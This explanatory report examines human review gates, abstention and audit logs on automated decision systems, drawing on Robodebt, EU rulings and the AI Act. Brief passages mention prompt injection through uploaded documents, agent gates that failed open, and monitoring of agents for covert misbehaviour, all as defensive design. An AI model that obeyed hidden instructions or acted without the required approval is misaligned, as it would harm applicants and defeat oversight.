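# Human review gates, abstention and audit logs as controls on AI decision-support systems

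## What does it mean to keep an automated assessment within its authority?

A decision-support system is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation for use in deciding a case. Benefit offices use such systems to assess claims, employers to sort job applicants, banks to screen transactions and hospitals to rank patients by risk. A system's authority is the set of actions the organisation permits it to take, on specified cases and under specified conditions. Organisations keep a system within its authority by using human gates, which hold a decision until a person acts on it, abstention, in which the model declines to assess a case, and audit logs, which record what happened.

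### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Benefit recipients declare their earnings every fortnight, and their entitlement depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office records what each employer paid the person over a year or part of a year. Software compared the two figures. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, the Department of Human Services then told the recipient to go online and explain any discrepancy. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights of the period. Wherever the resulting figure exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit, the department presumed an overpayment and raised a debt.

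In a hypothetical case, a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. The year's wages total $13,000. If the employer reported them against the whole financial year, as employers could, they average $500 across 26 fortnights. The software then assigns $500 of income to every fortnight on benefit and treats the student's thirteen truthful declarations as false.

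Data-matching and averaging were both in use before Robodebt. In earlier years, compliance officers investigated discrepancies in about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. The officer checked the records, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The then Commonwealth Ombudsman confirmed in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021) that averaging was a last resort. Robodebt removed the officer from most cases because the predicted savings depended on it. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years alone. It also left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so the department had reason to expect that averaging would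 become the normal outcome. By late January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The debts were unlawful because the Social Security Act 1991 ties entitlement to actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers had raised the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the periods the employer had declared. The Federal Court made a similar declaration in November. According to the Royal Commission, the government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

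### Accuracy, authority and responsibility

A system has authority to act on an assessment only if someone with the power to permit this has done so, however often its assessments match the facts. No one with that power had permitted the system to act on the average. Many of the figures were wrong, and much of the public anger was about them, but averaging gives the right answer for a person whose wages never vary, and the average alone was not a legally sufficient basis for that person's debt either. The refunds did not establish that every recipient had owed nothing. Manthorpe advised Services Australia, the agency that succeeded the department, to make clear to people that it could still raise a debt for the same period on other evidence.

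An automated system can fall outside its authority without any change in its code or error rate, because the law that authorises it can change. A later Australian case shows this more clearly than Robodebt does. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined a system that penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks such as interviews. Until 2022, the law required the decision-maker to reduce or cancel a person's payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that year made this discretionary, so someone had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling. The agencies did not update the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically, for 964 people, until the responsible department paused the cancellations in July 2024. The agencies' quality assurance never detected the error. The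 cancellations were unlawful even if the system had correctly recorded every missed task.

Under Robodebt, there was often nobody to answer for an individual debt, because the design had removed the person who would once have decided it. The burden fell first on recipients, who had to disprove debts with payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme placed ultimate responsibility on ministers of the former government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it and found serious corrupt conduct by two: one had misled officials of another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017.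 It referred neither to prosecutors because it lacked admissible evidence. Both findings concern what officials told other officials about the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear path to review, and that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

### Writing authority down

The department used much the same match between tax and benefit records before and after 2015, but the action that followed changed from opening a file to raising a debt. A useful statement of authority therefore starts with actions. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists several roles that a system can have in an administrative decision: it can make the decision, make an interim assessment, recommend an outcome to an official, guide the official through the facts and the law, or automate part of the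 fact-finding. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make similar distinctions between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and divide authority into rights over data, inferences, tools and actions. They present this as their own working vocabulary rather than an established scheme, but the separation is practical because permission to read a bank statement does not include permission to stop a payment.

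Actions alone don't define an automated assessment's authority, because the same action may be acceptable for one sort of case but not another, or only while some condition holds. In an invented example, a housing-allowance office receives 10,000 applications a month, and its director has signed the following table.

| Applications a month | Type of case and condition | What the system may do | Who decides |
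|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Evidence complete; clearly within the income and rent limits | Approve and start payment | The system, under the director's rules |
| 1,500 | Evidence complete; apparently outside the limits | Recommend refusal, never refuse | A reviewer |
| 1,000 | Evidence complete; model unsure | Pass the case on without an assessment | A caseworker |
| 1,500 | Evidence missing | Pass the case on with a list of what is missing | A caseworker |

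The ban on refusals applies however accurate the model is. A wrong approval costs the office money, some of which it can recover, but after a wrong refusal a tenant may lose the tenancy, and the director has decided that only a person may take that risk. If the model's recommended refusals were right 99 times in 100, that would be an argument for changing the table, but the system still would not be allowed to refuse until the director changed it.

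A table like this also has to cover outcomes that have the effect of a decision but are called something else. An application that sits in a queue for four months, or lapses because the system keeps requesting a document the applicant cannot get, has effectively been refused, even if no refusal letter is sent. Robodebt worked partly in this way, since a recipient's failure to respond was enough to produce a debt.

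### What each control does

A human gate is a point in the workflow that prevents a decision from taking effect until a named person, the reviewer, approves, changes or rejects it. In the housing office, the gate comes between a recommended refusal and the refusal letter.

Abstention works earlier than a review gate. The model gives no assessment of the case, and the office sends the case to a caseworker instead, a step known as deferral. Abstention limits which cases the model can influence. A gate cannot do this because the reviewer has usually already seen the model's answer.

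The audit log is a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs, the rules the system applied and what people did. It lets someone discover afterwards that the system acted outside the table and find the other cases in which it did so, but it does not prevent them.

Suppose a woman applies after changing jobs in March and uploads payslips only from the first job, which paid better. According to the table, this counts as missing evidence, so the model abstains and a caseworker writes to ask for the missing payslips.

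Without abstention, the model assesses her on the payslips it has, projects the higher wage across the year and recommends refusal. The gate still holds the letter back, but the reviewer sees a definite recommendation with nothing to mark it as guesswork. The outcome then depends on whether the reviewer notices that nine months of payslips are missing.

Suppose instead that there is an abstention rule but it fails. The applicant has uploaded a blank page by mistake, the software counts it as a payslip, and the file looks complete. If there is a human review gate, a reviewer has a chance to open the page before a decision is sent. Otherwise the refusal goes out that night, and she and her landlord learn of the problem at the same time.

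If a software update switches off the check for missing evidence for two weeks and a hurried reviewer approves a refusal, the applicant may appeal and win. The office can then correct her case, but without a log it cannot tell which other applicants the model assessed on incomplete evidence during those two weeks. It must either reopen every refusal by hand or wait for people to complain.

Services Australia was in that position in November 2019. Its records did not show which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to examine each debt and infer the method from patterns such as identical earnings in consecutive fortnights. Manthorpe reported that they eventually identified 525,648 averaged debts, about 70 per cent of those raised under the programme. Recovery continued on each debt until someone had classified it, so some people spent months repaying money that the government already knew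 it probably had no right to collect. Staff also did not have to record the reasons for their classifications. Recording the method in a single field when each debt was raised would have avoided most of this work.

### How close a person stands to the decision

In the closest form of oversight, a reviewer must approve each case before anything happens. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses the common term human-in-the-loop for this and contrasts it with human-on-the-loop, in which the system acts first and staff check flagged or selected cases soon afterwards, with the power to step in. Human-on-the-loop review suits reversible actions. In the housing office, a supervisor might check a sample of the previous day's approvals each morning and stop any payment that should not have started. It would suit refusals poorly,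 because a tenant may have lost the flat before the supervisor sees the sample.

The most distant form of review is of aggregate results, such as approval rates by district, the share of refusals that applicants overturn on appeal, and the number of cases waiting. Totals can reveal a fault that no single file would show, as the 76 per cent figure at Robodebt did. That figure was available in January 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three years. In April 2017 the Ombudsman examined the business rules and said he was satisfied that they captured the legal requirements, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound. Review at this distance comes after the harm, and it needs someone willing to act on what the totals show.

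An office can use all of these at once for different rows of its table. Poursoltan and colleagues warn against treating them as a ladder with full automation at the top. Only approval of each case is strictly a human gate, and whether a particular arrangement satisfies the law depends on separate legal tests.

### Score, threshold and confidence

Most systems use a numerical score to separate clear cases from unsure ones. Suppose the housing model scores every complete application from 0 to 100, where a high score means that the application closely resembles ones the office has rightly approved. A threshold is a cut-off that attaches an action to the score. The office has set two thresholds, so the system approves applications scoring above 90, recommends refusal to a reviewer for those below 30, and abstains on those in between. Choosing the thresholds is partly a calculation that weighs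 the consequences of errors against caseworkers' time.

Confidence is an estimate of how likely the assessment is to be right. A score of 90 can safely be read as a 90 per cent chance of being correct only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that of 1,000 applications assessed with 90 per cent confidence, about 900 turn out as predicted. People often read scores this way, but calibration isn't guaranteed, and somebody has to check it against real outcomes.

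Even a well-calibrated model can be confident about a case it should not have assessed. Poursoltan and colleagues mention that some models return "I don't know" when a case is too unlike their training data, but the woman with the missing payslips may look ordinary on the documents she did send. The housing office therefore treats missing evidence as a separate condition and does not rely on a low score or low confidence to catch it. An application with a score of 2 and a confidence of 99 per cent still goes to a reviewer, because under the table's rules the system may never refuse an application, however high its confidence.

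Changing a threshold is also the easiest way to expand a system's authority without anyone authorizing it. If a technician lowers the approval cut-off from 90 to 80 to clear a backlog, and 700 more applications pass each month, the system now decides 700 cases a month that caseworkers used to decide, even though the director's table has not changed. The cut-offs should therefore be in the table the director signs, and the log should show who changed them and when.

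## What does the law require of human review and of records?

The director of the housing office cannot fill in the table of authority freely, because the law limits which decisions an organisation may leave to software. Two regulations matter most in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made without a person. The AI Act will require organisations to make human oversight possible and to keep logs, but its main duties do not start until December 2027. Canada, the United Kingdom and California have each set different limits.

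### The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data.

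The rule covers favourable decisions too. Each of the housing office's 6,000 automatic approvals a month grants a legal entitlement, so in the EU the office would need a law that authorises them. Its 1,500 recommended refusals fall outside Article 22 only if the reviewer really decides them, and the article doesn't define how much the reviewer has to do. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has partly clarified this. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the board has consistently said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Three sets of court rulings address what that means.

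### SCHUFA: a score can be the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision about the loan.

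The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court read the word "decision" broadly, and it relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. It also reasoned that, under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

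An organisation therefore can't escape Article 22 just by placing an employee between the score and the letter. But the court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the case concerned a score that one company sold to another. If the housing office's reviewers approve 1,490 of the 1,500 recommended refusals, they may be approving whatever they see, or the model may nearly always be right, so a court would have to find out what the reviewers did.

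### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person can find out

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's creditworthiness insufficient. The customer asked for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given enough information. In a further dispute over how to enforce that finding, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

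In February 2025 the Court of Justice held (case C-203/22) that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a full description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must submit the material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't require that the trade secret always prevail.

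The ruling interprets the right of access in Article 15. The court drew on Article 22 to explain its purpose, since a person who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot usefully contest it. The ruling also bears on records, because the housing office could not explain the procedure it "actually applied" to an application last March if it had since changed the model and kept no record of the earlier version.

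### Uber: review that was little more than symbolic

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case brought by drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber's software had flagged signs of fraud, and Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had then examined the cases and made the decisions. The lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found that the human intervention amounted to little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown how much its employees' input influenced the outcome or what qualifications and knowledge they had, and the drivers had no opportunity to be heard beforehand.

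Uber nominally had a human review gate, but it lost because it could not prove that the gate worked. In a companion judgment on the same day, the court treated Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers and its automatic setting of fares as decisions under Article 22. Few organisations would think to have a person review these decisions, since each one is small and takes seconds.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 has since gone further for this kind of work, with specific rules on human oversight and on human review of automated decisions (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*). Under one of them, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

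### Will Article 22 change?

Article 22 still has its original wording, but a proposal to amend it is under negotiation. The European Commission's draft is dated 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Article 22 is now worded as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, whereas the draft would say that the law permits them on certain conditions. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then become lawful simply because a company had built its service around it.

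The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text appeared to have removed the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft restated in its preamble the right not to be subject to automated processing. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Organisations therefore have to work with the present text and the rulings on it.

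### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's duties on oversight and logging apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists one group of these, which includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, select job applicants or rate creditworthiness. The housing office's model would normally belong to this group. The Act exempts a bank's fraud-detection software from the creditworthiness category. Annex I covers another group, AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

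The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text of July 2026) lists five abilities that the provider must give the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are invented.

| What the person must be able to do | In the housing office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The reviewer knows that the model reads handwritten payslips badly, and notices when refusals double overnight |
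| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it | The reviewer knows that a definite recommendation makes people less likely to open the file |
| Interpret the output correctly | The reviewer knows that a score of 20 does not mean a 20 per cent chance that the applicant qualifies |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The reviewer can approve an application that the model recommended refusing |
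| Intervene or stop the system so that it halts safely | A supervisor can switch off automatic approvals and send the waiting cases to caseworkers |

Article 14 requires that a reviewer be able to reverse an output, but it does not generally require a human gate, where someone must approve a decision before it takes effect. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a system that acts without prior approval while a supervisor monitors it could comply if the risk is low enough.

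Article 14 requires a gate only for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

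The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think that normal use presents a risk as the Act defines it, and tell people when a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff. The article doesn't limit how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour, although a reviewer with forty seconds per file is unlikely to have the necessary support.

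### Can anyone enforce awareness of automation bias?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names any. But the Act requires only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is unclear what a provider must do to produce it or how a regulator could show it was missing.

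Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the instructions is not enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. A provider could object that its duty is to enable awareness and that it has no control over what a reviewer thinks. But in Laux and Ruschemeier's view, a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not met the standard, and automation bias among reviewers could serve as evidence of a breach. A breach can bring a substantial fine.

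Their reading gives meaning to the word "effective", but it makes the provider responsible for things the deployer controls. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the deployer decides how many cases reviewers get, how much training they receive and how tired they are by the end of a shift. All of these can contribute to automation bias. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that the deployer's duties on competence, training and support extend to the causes the deployer controls.

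Automation bias would be difficult to prove even if courts accepted all of this. A reviewer who approves one wrong refusal may have trusted the model too much, misread a payslip or made a defensible judgement. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-running a review process as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers knew about automation bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

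An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring, in which a provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which misses the target. A reviewer who lets the selection stand may have deferred to the system, or may have concluded that a difference of one person among twenty applicants isn't unfair. EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's 80 per cent target.

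A provider that fears liability also has reason to design its system so that reviewers reject sound recommendations. The deployer and the people whose cases the reviewers get wrong bear the harm from those errors.

A regulator could probably act on the clearest failures, such as instructions that don't mention the problem or reviewers who get only a few seconds per case. Beyond that, the duty depends on evidence that organisations would have to collect themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates data protection in the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist that DLA Piper also recommends to companies. It includes tracking how often reviewers override the system, how quickly they respond and how many errors they find. DLA Piper warns that when there are almost no overrides, the model may be excellent or reviewers may be relying on it too much.

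### What the AI Act requires of logs

High-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor operation. It specifies which fields to record only for remote biometric identification systems.

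| Field | Remote biometric identification | Other high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use, with date and time | Required | Not specified |
| Reference database that the system searched | Required | Not specified |
| Input data that led to a match | Required | Not specified |
| Identity of the people who verified the result | Required | Not specified |

The housing office's log could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 12 without naming the reviewer who approved a refusal or showing how long the file was open. An authority might argue that the deployer cannot monitor the system properly without such data, but the article does not settle the point. Laux and Ruschemeier's expert witness would also need these records, which Uber lacked in Amsterdam.

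Providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control. This duty falls on providers under Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, and on deployers under Article 26. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

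Six months is a short time to keep logs of decisions about benefits. Services Australia began sorting its averaged debts in November 2019, four years after Robodebt began. Logs deleted after six months would not have helped with most of those debts. The housing office should treat the wording about intended purpose as the main rule and keep its logs at least until the time for appeals has passed.

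A technical standard may eventually supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission publishes a reference to the final standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Following the draft carries no such presumption, and a provider that builds its logs around it now may have to rebuild them.

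### When the AI Act's duties begin

The duties were postponed partly because the standards were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

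Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a company puts a recruitment tool into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change. So the housing office could run its present model for almost four more years before Article 14 applied to it.

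The same regulation relaxed a duty that already applies to providers and deployers. They previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Article 26's stricter requirement that reviewers of high-risk systems be competent and trained will still take effect, but not before the end of 2027.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and California

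Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement when a system's effects are more serious. The directive, which has applied since 2019, is a binding policy for federal departments rather than a statute. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels. At Levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. The housing office's table is similar, but the director sorted outcomes rather than whole systems.

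The United Kingdom now generally allows human review to come after an automated decision. It kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what is meaningful. Organisations may generally make significant decisions solely by automated means if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Data protection law would therefore allow a British housing office to let its model refuse applicants outright and offer human review afterwards, by which time an applicant may have lost the flat.

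California's SB 1120, a 2024 law in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use software in reviewing requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may do that. Approvals can still be automatic.

In September 2026 California followed with a law that allows only people to dismiss workers. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work, SB 7, in October 2025. Such rules determine who must sign a decision, but a physician or manager can defeat them by signing whatever the software proposes, as a reviewer can under Article 22.

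California's privacy regulations specify more exactly what the human reviewer must do. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, in fields such as employment, lending and housing, must tell people beforehand, among other duties. These rules do not apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The Amsterdam court looked for similar involvement at Uber, but California's regulations set out the test in advance, so a business can consult it before designing its process.

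The state also requires records to be kept longer than the AI Act does. Since October 2025, its employment discrimination rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which gives rejected applicants time to complain and preserves evidence for investigators.

### Does any of these laws require abstention?

None of these rules requires a model to decline a case. Several come close, but each leaves the choice to a person. The AI Act requires providers to let a reviewer disregard the system in a particular case. It also requires deployers, as far as they control the input data, to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. California's insurance law bars software from denying treatment, and Canada's directive bars it from making the final decision at the higher levels, but both still allow software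 to recommend a refusal based on little evidence.

If an office's model guessed the income of the woman who uploaded payslips from only one of her two jobs, and recommended refusal, the office could still satisfy every rule on human review, provided that a competent reviewer with enough time and authority made the decision. Administrative law may separately forbid a refusal that lacks sufficient evidence, much as Australian social security law ruled out debts based only on averages. That duty applies to the office's decision, not the model's recommendation, so the director has to set the rule that the model must abstain when payslips are missing.

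## How does a human gate stop a decision from taking effect?

The housing office's director has ruled that only a person may refuse an application. Suppose the model scores an application 22 because the rent on the tenancy agreement is slightly over the limit. The gate must stop any refusal letter from going out until a reviewer has decided the case, even if a program crashes or the reviewer is off sick.

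### One refusal, step by step

The model first writes a proposal, which is only a database record of the application number, the proposed action, the reason, the documents the model used and the model's version. A rule then checks whether the proposal needs review. Here, every proposed refusal needs review. The rule runs in a separate program, so nothing in the model's output can switch it off.

The system next stores the case as pending and places it in a reviewer's queue. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business platform where AI agents carry out tasks for retail chains and other companies. The platform writes the pending state to permanent storage, so the hold survives a restart, which could erase it if it were kept only in memory.

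The reviewer opens the tenancy agreement and notices that the rent includes heating, which the office deducts under its rules. She can approve the refusal, reject it or change it, and she changes it to an approval at the lower rent. If she had sent the case back to the model for redrafting, the new proposal would also have needed her approval.

Only the executor, a separate program, can send letters and start payments. Before doing either, it checks that a reviewer with the necessary authority approved this exact proposal and that the file has not changed since. If the reviewer approves a refusal at eleven and the applicant uploads a new tenancy agreement at noon, the approval is out of date and the case returns to the queue.

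An organisation with many systems can run the queue as a shared service. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes such a service, with separate settings for when a case needs a person, who reviews it, what the reviewer may do and where they receive the request. The office can then change who reviews refusals without rewriting the housing software. The paper reports no evaluation of the design.

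### Why the model must not be able to send the letter

If the program that runs the model also holds the password to the letter system, the gate works only while that program follows the procedure. A bug or a developer's shortcut can skip the review step. A language model may also follow an instruction hidden in an uploaded document. Telling the model never to send a refusal without approval does not stop the program from sending one.

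Pan and Hou's platform runs proposal, review and execution as separate processes, and every real action must pass through one gateway. The gateway checks that the request is well formed, that the user has permission and that the action stays within the right company and location. It holds riskier actions until a person confirms them. It also looks for duplicates before acting, because a program that crashes after sending a letter but before recording that it did so may send it again.

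Bypassing the gateway is "architecturally impossible", as Pan and Hou claim, only if no other program has the same access, and somebody has to check that. Their evidence for separate review is also weaker than it looks. The reviewer they tested was another language model. Removing it raised the rate of high-risk operations executed without review from 0.5 to 6.3 per cent, but that rate was almost bound to rise without a reviewer.

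Cheng and Cheng's design relies more on trusting the agent. The agent requests a decision from the review service, waits for the answer and then carries out the action itself, so it could still act after a rejection. The housing office could use such a service to manage its queue, but the executor would have to check the approval itself.

The Australian system that unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments could both decide on a cancellation and carry it out. If it could only have proposed cancellations, each case would have waited for an official.

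### When a check fails, the case stays pending

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a practitioner's account of two home-built gates that failed. One was a queue that held an AI agent's actions until a person approved them. An audit found that some scripts went ahead when a component they needed was missing, and that the gate did not always check commands before they ran. An action could therefore take effect without the person's consent while the system showed it as approved.

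The other gate was meant to stop an agent from changing code until it had reproduced the fault it was trying to fix. The gate relied on another program and stopped enforcing its rule when that program was missing.

Engineers call this failing open. It happens easily when a script goes ahead unless a checker blocks it, because a missing checker can't block anything. A gate that fails closed requires a recorded approval before anything happens, so an error or a timeout leaves the case pending. Jarmak's examples come from one person's systems and don't show how common the problem is, but the housing office can test for it with little effort by disabling each component in a test copy and checking whether a letter is still sent.

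Missing evidence needs the same treatment. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps consultants decide whether to release a new version of a system that answers questions from a company's documents. The tool can return promote, manual review, block or not evaluable, but never promote when evidence is missing. If the model that scores the answers returns something unusable, the tool sends the case to a person instead of recording a zero, which would look like a very bad score that the model had measured. In the housing office, the software must not record a payslip it cannot read as an income of zero, because that could get the applicant approved.

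A complete and correctly formatted answer can still be poor. Zeloni and colleagues tested a cheap scoring model on 1,200 examples, and all its responses were correctly formatted. But given one answer that was faithful to its sources and one that was not, the model would have ranked the faithful one higher only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A gate that checks only for missing or malformed responses would have let its scores through.

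Pan and Hou's platform shows a warning instead of blocking an action when the model reviewer objects but reports confidence below 0.6. This reduces false alarms, which Pan and Hou put at 5 to 8 per cent, but it would be a bad rule for refusals, where an uncertain objection is a good reason to wait.

Waiting for review can harm new applicants, who receive nothing while their case is pending. If the gate also covers cancellations, a current tenant keeps receiving the allowance during the review. Jarmak recommends specifying what pauses, what the system stores, what nobody may do in the meantime, what ends the pause and when an approval expires. The housing office would pause only the one application and forbid anyone to close it or let it lapse. After ten working days the case might go to a supervisor, but the refusal must never take effect just because the deadline has passed.

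Staff also need a way to bypass the gate in an emergency. Jarmak would record who used it, why, how far the exception went, what evidence they had and what must happen next. For example, a supervisor could start a provisional payment to a tenant who faces eviction on Friday, and a reviewer could finish the case the following week.

### Which cases should stop at the gate?

Suppose the office's reviewers have 500 hours a month. If they review only the 1,500 recommended refusals, they have 20 minutes for each. If they also review the 6,000 automatic approvals, they have four minutes per case, and a reviewer who needs ten minutes to read a tenancy agreement will start to skim.

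Pan and Hou used 537 tasks from their platform to compare full checks on every task with checks adjusted to the risk. Full checks cost $0.098 a task instead of $0.041 and took 42 seconds instead of 22. The rate of unreviewed high-risk operations was about the same, at 0.6 and 0.5 per cent. Fewer tasks succeeded with full checks, which Pan and Hou attribute to timeouts and needless interruptions. But language models did most of the extra checking, so the comparison is little evidence of what happens when people have less time per case. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only flagged cases raised detection by about 15 per cent over blanket review, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That experiment tested the monitoring of AI agents for covert misbehaviour, which is very different from assessing housing claims.

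A trigger misses some mistakes and stops some sound decisions. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 automatic approvals are wrong. A trigger that catches 40 of them and also flags 1 per cent of the sound ones sends reviewers about 100 cases a month. The other 20 wrong approvals take effect without review.

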